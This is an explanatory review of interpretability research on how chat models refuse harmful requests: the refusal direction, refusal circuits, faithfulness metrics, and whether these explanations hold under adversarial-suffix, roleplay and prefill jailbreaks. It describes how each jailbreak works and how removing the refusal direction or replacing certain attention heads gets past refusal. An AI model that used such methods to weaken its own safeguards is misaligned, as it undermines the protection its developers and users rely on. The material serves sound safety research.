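# Do explanations of refusal in language models hold up under jailbreak attacks?

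## What is a refusal circuit, and how was it found?

A refusal circuit is the set of components inside a chat model, and the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible when the model declines a request. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not refuse harmful requests. Developers add refusal in a later stage of training, called fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow ordinary instructions and decline dangerous ones. Researchers look for refusal circuits as part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a model's outputs by the computations that lead to them.

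Much of this research builds on a result about a single direction in a model's internal activations, which is simpler than a circuit. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a direction in each that stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added. They found this direction using plain requests, but many of the failures that worry developers come from deliberate attacks.

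### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers measure its strength by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with when the jailbreak is used. Three kinds of jailbreak appear often in research on refusal.

An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request. It usually makes no sense to a human reader. Some suffixes work for a single request and others for many, though Arditi and colleagues had difficulty finding any that worked across prompts and models.

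A roleplay attack surrounds a request with readable text that contains a persona, a scenario and instructions. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) divides this wrapper into three parts: a persona and assignment before the request, a scenario around it, and a closing block with the task, the rules and the output format. The study tests all eight combinations of including or omitting each part, while keeping the request the same. This can show which parts change the model's behaviour and whether any part works only in combination with others.

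A prefill attack fixes the opening words of the model's own answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including the answer so far. Every model family that Arditi and colleagues examined usually began its refusals with one of a small set of phrases, such as "I cannot". The attack replaces those words with an opening that already agrees to the request. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that safety training can be fragile over these first few tokens.

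The three attacks may not work the same way inside the model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say that different jailbreaks likely use different mechanisms, so an explanation of refusal that holds up under one attack may fail under another.

### The parts of the model

A chat model represents each token of its input by a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer of the model adds its output to that vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. If $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ when it enters layer $l$, the layer makes two additions:

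$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term depends on the vectors of all tokens up to and including $i$. It is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to token $i$. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) term depends only on the vector at token $i$. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a probability for every possible next token.

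Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a researcher can measure how far the output of any single head or MLP layer points in a given direction. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space as the residual stream, and the measurement is the dot product of the output with that vector. The refusal signal is the strength of the model's activations along the refusal direction on a given prompt. Individual heads can raise or lower a signal like this. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer, found a small fraction of heads whose output correlates strongly and negatively with refusal.

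Chat models receive the user's message inside a template of marker tokens. The markers after the message, called assistant-start tokens, signal that the assistant's turn begins, and they matter more than the rest of the prompt. They are the last tokens the model reads before it answers. Because they are the same for every request, any information they carry about a particular request has come from earlier tokens through attention.

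*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) estimates that activations effectively use between about 8 and 15 dimensions at the token where the template ends and the answer begins. These estimates cover OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The first three models used more than 33 dimensions at tokens within the text. Even unrelated directions overlap a good deal in so few dimensions, so reports that a direction resembles the refusal direction at the token before the answer call for care.

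### The tools

The simplest causal test is ablation, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with something neutral, and sees how the output changes. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies chosen activations from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run then shows the first run's behaviour.

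*Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, an undated and unpublished project write-up by Tan, applies patching to a model with 18 layers. Tan wrote pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as a plan to start a gang and a plan to start a business, and copied the residual stream from the harmful run into the harmless one, layer by layer and token by token. The copy had an effect only at the differing word up to about layer 6, and only at the last token after layer 12. Between those layers, the effect moved gradually from the differing word to the last token. The middle layers therefore carry the relevant information from the harmful word to the point where the answer begins.

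Patching every connection in a large model one at a time takes too long, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) warns that the estimate for a component can have the wrong sign.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Weng and colleagues trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using what single attention and MLP layers add to the residual stream. A harm signal is internal activity that separates the two groups, whether or not the model goes on to refuse. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

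The remaining two tools are meant to make a model's internal workings easier to read. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated functions, so a list of active neurons explains little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a small number of active features, many of which a person can label. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* applied this method to refusal in Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-IT.

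An attribution graph maps, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. Lindsey and colleagues drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When a user asks it directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which activate more general features for harmful requests and refusals. Those general features make the model more likely to begin its answer with "I", as its refusals typically do. However, the graphs describe a simplified replacement for the model, and they don't explain the attention patterns, which are copied from the original. The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

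### How Arditi and colleagues extracted the direction

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They drew the harmful ones at random from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and took the harmless ones from Alpaca, which contains everyday tasks such as describing two benefits of going to college. For validation, they used another 32 of each kind, with the harmful ones from HarmBench. They kept the extraction and validation instructions out of the later tests.

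They then ran each model on all the training prompts and recorded the residual stream at every layer $l$ and at every assistant-start token $i$. For each combination they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts, averaged them over the harmless prompts, and subtracted the second mean from the first:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(t).$$

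Averaging largely cancels out the topics and wordings of individual requests, leaving the consistent difference between the two groups. The vector's direction shows how harmful and harmless prompts differ on average, and its length is the distance between the two averages.

This procedure gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and assistant-start token, or 160 in Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers and five such tokens. To compare the candidates quickly, the researchers measured refusal from the first token of the model's answer instead of generating the full answer. They identified the small set of tokens with which each model family begins its refusals, summed the probabilities the model gives to those tokens, and converted the sum $P$ into log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. The value is above zero when the model is more likely than not to begin with a refusal.

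They used this measure to score every candidate vector on the validation prompts, and chose the one whose removal lowered refusal most on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to raise the average measure on harmless prompts above zero, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts almost unchanged. The vector also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where it may represent little more than the word "I". This last condition guards against a trivial result, because simply blocking the words would also stop a model from saying "I cannot".

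The position of the chosen vector varied between models. It came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3 8B, at the fifth token from the end, and from layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, at the last token. Some vectors also passed by much more than others. Adding the vector raised the measure on harmless prompts to 6.851 in Gemma 7B but only to 0.126 in Llama-3 70B, where it barely passed. Arditi and colleagues picked the vector because it controlled refusal on 64 plain prompts, so its control over refusal on further plain prompts confirms only that the effect generalises within that kind of prompt.

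### Adding and removing it

The first intervention adds the vector $r$ to the residual stream, at every token but only at the layer from which it came:

$$x' = x + r.$$

This moves the activations of a harmless prompt towards the average for harmful ones. The second removes the direction. With $\hat{r}$ for the same vector scaled to length one,

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x).$$

The term in brackets is the amount of $x$ that lies along the direction. The formula subtracts that amount and leaves the part of $x$ at right angles to the direction unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, if $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The subtraction is repeated at every layer and every token so that no later component can add the direction back.

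Arditi and colleagues tried both on 13 chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama-3 (8 and 70 billion). For removal they used the 100 harmful instructions of JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories from fraud to physical harm. They checked each answer for stock refusal phrases and ran it through Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Without intervention the models refused nearly all of the requests. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. In Llama-3 8B, for which the paper gives exact values, the share of answers with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share classified as safe fell from 97% to 15%.

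The gap between 1% and 15% shows that an answer without a refusal is not always harmful. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, a Llama-3 70B model without the direction replied that there is none. A model also sometimes opens with a refusal phrase and then supplies the harmful content anyway.

To test the effect of adding the vector, the researchers used 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, which the models ordinarily answer. With the vector added, the models refused them. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, and its response described the information as potentially dangerous.

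Two checks address whether the direction is specific to refusal. In the first, models without it scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, with Qwen 7B and Yi 34B as the main exceptions. However, all 13 models did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that touches on conspiracy theories and stereotypes. In the second, a user asked Llama-3 8B, with the direction removed, to repeat the sentence the original model uses to refuse, and it did. The paper takes this as a sign that the intervention acts on something more abstract than the choice of words.

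The same method works on newer models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) repeated it on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses a close variant on Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, with adding and removing the refusal direction as sanity checks.

### The system prompt

Based on these results, Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but one of their own experiments limits the claim that it is necessary. They removed the direction from six models and measured the attack success rate on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without each model's default system prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation and tells the model how to behave.

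| Model | Direction intact, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The system prompt made little difference for the Qwen models but a large difference for Llama-2 7B, where the success rate was 22.6% with the prompt and 79.9% without it. The larger Llama-2 models showed the same pattern.

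The content of the default system prompts explains little of the gap between Llama-2 and Qwen. Llama-2's prompt prohibits harmful, unethical or illegal answers, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But when the researchers gave the Llama-2 prompt to the Qwen models, the success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% in Qwen 14B. They also tried 12 different system prompts on both 7B models. The success rate averaged 30.0% for Llama-2 (standard deviation 23.3 points) and 76.7% for Qwen (standard deviation 5.9 points). Llama-2 seems to respond more strongly to system-level instructions in general, but the researchers leave this for others to test.

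With the default system prompt, more than three quarters of the harmful requests to Llama-2 7B still failed after the refusal direction was removed from the residual stream. Some of these failures may be answers that were too tame for the classifier to count as harmful, and we can't tell them apart from true refusals using the success rates alone. Even so, the system prompt held back harmful answers through something other than this direction. The direction alone therefore doesn't fully explain refusal in Llama-2, even when no attacker has changed the input.

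### Why a direction is not yet a circuit

The direction carries the decision to refuse at a certain stage of the computation, but finding it doesn't show which components produce it or which later components use it to generate the text of a refusal. Arditi and colleagues studied individual components only in a preliminary analysis of one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B.

Researchers describe a circuit by treating the model as a graph. In *MechRL* (2026), the nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, and the edges carry one component's output to another's input. A circuit is a part of this graph that runs from input to output and is responsible for a particular behaviour. *SafeEvo* (2026) requires a refusal circuit to be a sparse subset of the components that can express refusal in isolation.

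The usual measure of success is faithfulness, which expresses how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's output. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, compute it from a clean run, in which the behaviour occurs, and a corrupted run, in which it does not. For a circuit $C$ and some measure $m$ of the behaviour,

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C\text{ only}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})},$$

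where "$C$ only" means that the edges in the circuit keep their clean values and all others take their corrupted ones. They count a circuit as faithful from 85% upwards. The score always belongs to a particular pair of runs, and a different choice of corrupted run can yield a different circuit.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used this method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look for the edges that matter before and after the refusal direction at layer 15. Before that layer, a connected set of 699 edges out of 260,956 was enough to restore 98.84% of the activation along the direction after the researchers projected it out. After that layer, they traced the effect of an intervention that pushes the model away from refusal, which cut refusals of harmful prompts from 98.44% to 3.13%. When the effect could spread through only 8,000 selected edges, about 4% of the candidates, refusals still fell to 9.38%,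 while a random set of the same size had no detectable effect.

These numbers suggest that a compact circuit exists, but the two authors caution that the second set of edges transmits an artificial push along the direction, which does not establish that the same edges produce refusal without intervention. The same caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' finding that between 8% and 11% of the edges recover 85% of the effect of adding or subtracting the direction in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They considered only edges from the intervention layer onwards, so their circuits include the edges that read the direction but not those that write it.

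The evidence so far outlines which parts of a model produce refusal. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families (1 to 27 billion parameters) with their fine-tuned versions. In the fine-tuned models, attention in the early layers did most to separate harmful from harmless prompts, while late MLP layers did most to raise the odds of refusal words. Fine-tuning strengthened the late MLP layers' contribution in all 18 pairs but did not systematically improve how well early attention separated the prompts. The final quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution before fine-tuning and 64% after it.

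Tan found that the MLP layers in Gemma 2B contribute most earlier, between layers 6 and 12 of 18. The two findings need not conflict, because Tan measured what the components add along the refusal direction, while Weng and colleagues measured what they add to the odds of certain words. Plausibly, the middle layers determine whether the model refuses, and layers near the end turn that into specific words.

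Lists of important heads can also mislead. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) ranks heads by how much they contribute along a chosen direction, and states that this finds influential components without characterising the whole circuit. In Tan's project, eight heads that attend from the last token to the harmful word accounted for about 90% of the refusal measure in the paired prompts, and replacing their outputs was enough to get past refusal. But removing the same heads did not seem to reduce refusals on more varied plain requests with a different structure. Tan concluded that many components compute refusal together and doubted that a clearly defined circuit exists. The study was small and used few test prompts.

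### What the direction stands for

Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. They acknowledge that its meaning remains unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple interpretation.

The extraction method cannot show whether the vector represents harmfulness or refusal. The models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages mixes whatever marks a request as harmful with whatever leads to a refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* instead subtracts the average over prompts the model answered from the average over prompts it refused, which ties the vector more closely to refusal. The two contrasts will still overlap as long as models refuse mainly harmful prompts.

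Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from four chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models, which do not refuse. Harmful prompts activated it there too, and harmless ones did not. The team infers that fine-tuning reuses a representation the base model already has. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson regards the direction in the finished OLMo-3 model as largely a product of fine-tuning. A direction extracted separately from the base model had a cosine of only 0.155 with the finished model's direction, on a scale where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated.

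The two measurements can both be right, because a vector may separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base model without being the vector that separates them best. But if it responds to harm in a model that never refuses, at least part of its signal is about harm. *Minionese* (2026) recounts later work that extracted separate directions for harm and for refusal and found more than one direction that can mediate refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) treats adding and removing a direction as a test of its relevance rather than as proof of causal mediation.

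A jailbreak could separate these possible meanings, because the model might recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. A vector built from cases in which harm and refusal coincide can't show which of the two it would track then. In the original result, the 128 harmful requests used for training and the 32 used for validation were single instructions in the model's ordinary chat template, with no persona, appended string or partly written answer. Cheng and colleagues drew on the same public collections when they repeated the extraction in 2026. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages for plain harmful requests and plain harmless ones, and no jailbreaks were used to compute those averages or to select the direction.

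## What would it mean for the explanation to survive an attack, and how can that be measured?

A successful jailbreak does not by itself refute the refusal-direction explanation. The explanation holds that a model refuses when the refusal signal is strong and complies when it is weak, so it predicts compliance when an attack weakens the signal. Counterexamples would be compliance with a strong signal or refusal with a weak one. Attack success rate alone can't reveal either, because it doesn't measure the signal.

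An example shows how to count these cases. Suppose a researcher applies jailbreak attacks to 100 harmful requests, and the model complies with 60 and refuses 40. The researcher also measures the refusal signal on each prompt and classifies it as strong or weak, using a threshold set earlier on plain requests.

| Invented numbers | Model complies | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | 50 | 4 | 54 |
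| Strong signal | 10 | 36 | 46 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The explanation is right in 86 of 100 cases, compared with 60 for always guessing that the model would comply, so the signal adds a good deal of information. It leaves 10 compliances and 4 refusals unexplained. The 10 compliances matter more for safety because the model produced a harmful answer even though its refusal signal looked normal.

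The comparison with guessing matters because many attacks succeed almost always or almost never. If the model had complied with 95 of the 100 requests, guessing that it would always comply would have been right 95 times, so 86 correct predictions would be a poor result. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing which attacks worked will overstate how well the explanation predicts compliance.

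### Four tests

Even good agreement in such a table is only a correlation, because an attack could weaken the signal as a side effect and cause compliance in some other way. Researchers can mean at least four things by an explanation surviving an attack, and a circuit can survive in one sense but not in another.

The easiest test is to measure the components' outputs on the plain and attacked versions of the same request and see whether they stay active. The researcher also needs to check the model's answer, because the explanation predicts that the components will become less active when the model complies. The token position and layer matter too. In a prefill attack, the attacker's words come after the assistant-start tokens, and attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at those tokens are identical with and without the attack. A measurement there would show no change even if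 the attack worked. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that the refusal direction typically emerges in the middle layers and rarely in the early ones, so measuring it in an early layer may reveal little.

Another test is whether the model refuses again when the researcher copies the components' activations from the plain run into the attacked run. A fair test restores only as much as the attack removed. Arditi and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests by adding the refusal direction, so a large enough addition will produce a refusal whether or not the attack affected that direction.

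The researcher can also run the circuit alone on attacked prompts and check whether it reproduces the full model's output. The result depends partly on how the researcher found the circuit. *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) compares two methods on harmful requests with adversarial suffixes. Attribution patching, applied to edges, did not find faithful circuits with fewer than 10% of the model's edges, but subnetwork probing, which learns through training which parts to keep, found faithful circuits of about that size. So finding one unfaithful circuit doesn't rule out a small faithful one. To test whether a circuit found on plain requests still works under attack, the researcher has to keep that circuit fixed and change only the prompts, rather than fit a new circuit to the attacked prompts.

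The last test is whether the explanation predicts which attacks succeed, as in the invented example. The researcher should make these predictions for attacks not used to set the threshold, and compare them with predictions from simpler features, such as prompt length or attack type. A signal that only distinguishes suffix attacks from roleplay attacks would provide no information beyond the attack type.

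These tests overlap with the usual criteria for circuits. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists three: faithfulness, minimality (every component in the circuit is necessary) and completeness (the circuit includes every component the model uses for the behaviour). Attacks mainly threaten completeness, because a component that does nothing on plain requests will not appear in a circuit found on them, even if it determines the outcome under attack. The standard check for completeness is to ablate random parts of the circuit and see whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike. That check could miss the same component if it is run only on plain requests.

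### What can cause compliance and what did

Researchers often show that a component matters for refusal by suppressing it and seeing that the model then complies. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) does this for individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Removing head 7 in layer 27 substantially raised the attack success rate on three datasets, while removing head 17 in layer 13 lowered it. The study calls the first a safety head and the second a continuation head, which helps the model continue the text it has been given.

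The experiment shows that removing the safety head is enough to make the model more likely to comply, but it doesn't show that a real jailbreak suppresses that head. A jailbreak could leave the head's output unchanged and act on something later in the model.

Causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of an effect passes through a particular component, can separate these possibilities. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the effect of a component $e$ as

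$$S(e, x, x') = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, M_e(x'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(x, M_e(x))\big].$$

Here $M_e(x')$ is the value the component takes on input $x'$, and $Y(x, m)$ is a measure of the output when the model reads $x$ with the component held at $m$. Their experiments concern simple grammar and number tasks, but the formula also applies to jailbreaks if $x$ is the plain request, $x'$ is the attacked version and $Y$ is the log-odds of refusal. The score is then the change in the log-odds of refusal when the model reads the plain request with this one component set to the value it takes under attack. If the attack leaves the component's output unchanged, the score is zero, even if removing the component would have a large effect on refusal.

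*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to establish because many behaviours rely on several redundant pathways. Suppose two components can each trigger refusal alone, and an attack suppresses both. Copying one component's activation from the attacked run into the plain-request run changes nothing, because the other component still triggers refusal. Both therefore score zero on this test, although restoring either one in the attacked run would bring refusal back. If refusal instead needs both components, suppressing one stops refusal, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Researchers therefore need to copy activations in both directions between the runs, and to test groups of components as well as single ones.

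### Average and worst-case faithfulness

Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average over many prompts, but attackers look for exceptions. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the inputs on which a circuit and its model differ most. They studied three well-known circuits from small language models, all of which complete simple text patterns and none of which concerns refusal. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small reads that Tiffany and Sean went somewhere and that Sean gave an object to someone, and should continue with "Tiffany". In the greater-than task, the same model completes the end year of an event that began in, say, 1694. In the docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next parameter name in the description of a Python function.

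They isolated each circuit by resample ablation. For every input $x$, they took a corrupted input $\tilde{x}$ from the same task with details such as names changed, and gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the run on $\tilde{x}$. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the corrupted input should have little effect on the output.

They compared the circuit's output $C(x, \tilde{x})$ with the full model's output $M(x)$ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

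$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big) = \sum_t M(x)_t \log \frac{M(x)_t}{C(x,\tilde{x})_t}.$$

The sum is over all possible next tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the circuit gives very little probability to a token to which the model gives high probability.

For each task they drew 1,000 inputs and 1,000 corrupted inputs and tested all one million pairs. They also ran a milder version in which the corrupted input matched the original more closely, as in the research that first described the circuits. In the indirect-object task, for example, only the names differed, not the place or the object.

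| Circuit | Mean, any pair | 99th percentile, any pair | Maximum, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

Part of the high average divergence in the main test comes from mixing unrelated inputs, since the means are much lower for matched pairs. But even with matched pairs, the largest divergence for the indirect-object circuit was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. A circuit that looks accurate on average can therefore still fail badly on ordinary sentences.

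The failures also followed some patterns. In the worst pair for the indirect-object task, the model's most likely next word was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when romantic objects appear. This is only a hypothesis, as the other four pairs involved a basketball and the dataset contained just eight objects. For docstrings, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted input, which included a parameter called "file". The greater-than circuit did best, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

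A refusal circuit could have the same weakness if some component is inactive on plain requests but active in a roleplay scenario. The results for GPT-2 small, which has no safety training, make this plausible but can't show that it happens in chat models.

### How many samples are enough?

The same paper works out how many random samples are needed to put an upper bound on a high percentile of the divergence. Let $x_p$ be the true value at percentile $p$. The researcher draws $n$ independent samples, sorts them from low to high, and takes the value at position $\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. This value $\hat{x}_p$ is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that the bound holds:

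$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\mathrm{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\varepsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big).$$

Bounding the 95th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01 takes 1,282 samples, and the bound is the 1,231st smallest value. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236 samples. The million pairs in the main experiment are not independent, because each input appears in 1,000 of them. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01.

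These bounds are weak evidence that an explanation would survive an attack. A bound on the 95th percentile places no limit on the worst 5% of inputs, and an attacker needs only one of them. The attacker can also use inputs that random sampling would almost never include. If one prompt in a million breaks the circuit, 1,282 random prompts will miss all such prompts about 99.9% of the time, while an automated search for suffixes is designed to find them. Despite the paper's title, its worst cases came from random sampling, so a deliberate search might find larger divergences.

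### How stable are the scores and the circuits?

A faithfulness score also depends on how researchers compute it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-evaluated the indirect-object circuit, which the original study had reported to recover 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They varied whether they ablated whole components or single edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated each token position separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the model did. Others gave scores below zero, meaning it preferred the wrong name. Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, so a good average did not mean that the circuit matched the model on every prompt.

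Often no single method is correct. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model whose algorithm is known because it was compiled from a program. One of its edges carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's value with zero destroys the information, but replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit only under the first method.

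Researchers face a similar choice when they test a refusal circuit on an attacked prompt. They could replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the plain harmful request, which removes the influence of the attack's wording there. Or they could use activations from a harmless request in the same wrapper, which keeps the influence of the wording but removes that of the harmful content. The two methods measure different things, so a faithfulness score for "the circuit under attack" is hard to interpret unless researchers report which replacement they used.

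Statistical tests can at least show whether a result is better than chance. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits against three strict requirements. The circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should matter more than an edge on a random path added to the circuit.

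Two circuits built into models by hand met all three requirements. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences met the last two, and the docstring circuit met only the last. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits met none, and about half the edges of the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful. Yet both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

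Passing the first two tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. A circuit passes when the tests detect no difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one that exists. In a small refusal study, a circuit could pass because there were too few prompts. *MechRL* adds a useful control by replacing the circuit with a random one of the same size, which should be much less faithful if the particular edges matter.

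The circuit itself can change from one sample to the next. Méloux and colleagues found that small changes in the data or the settings led to very different circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap, for example by dividing the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either.

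The overlap between circuits found on different samples of plain requests is a baseline for jailbreak research. If that overlap is 40%, then a 40% overlap between the circuits found on plain and attacked requests is no evidence that the attack changed the mechanism.

Good results on plain requests don't show whether an explanation holds under attack. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) separates three claims: that a small set of components has a causal effect, that chance doesn't explain the result, and that the same components are reused in another setting. There is also no agreed standard for judging the third claim. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, reports no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalizable.

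### Circuits with guarantees

Some recent work replaces sampling with proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit $C$ to stay within a tolerance $\delta$ of the full model $G$ on every input near a set of examples $x_j$:

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\| \le \epsilon \text{ for some } j.$$

They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. On four image tasks, circuits found by ordinary sampling met this standard in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits always met it and were only slightly larger. But on one task, finding a proven circuit took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for sampling.

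This guarantee covers any input an attacker could find within the region, which a percentile bound does not. But the regions consist of small changes to an image, whereas jailbreaks add or rewrite whole passages of text. The networks were also small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification methods are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

Their paper also shows how testing components one at a time can mislead. In a toy example, two of a circuit's three components cancel each other out. Removing any one of the three gives the wrong output, so each seems necessary. But removing both of the components that cancel leaves the output correct, because the third is enough by itself. A list of attention heads that each affect refusal could include unnecessary heads for the same reason.

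Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee something different, namely that the circuit stays the same when someone edits the dataset used to find it. Their method deletes examples at random, searches for a circuit in what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if nearly all the searches select it. If each example is deleted with probability $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ and a component must appear in more than a share $\tau$ of the searches, the decisions hold for up to

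$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions. With a deletion probability of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, $r$ is 1. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, with values of $r$ up to 59. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the indirect-object task was as accurate as the ordinary one with 58% fewer edges.

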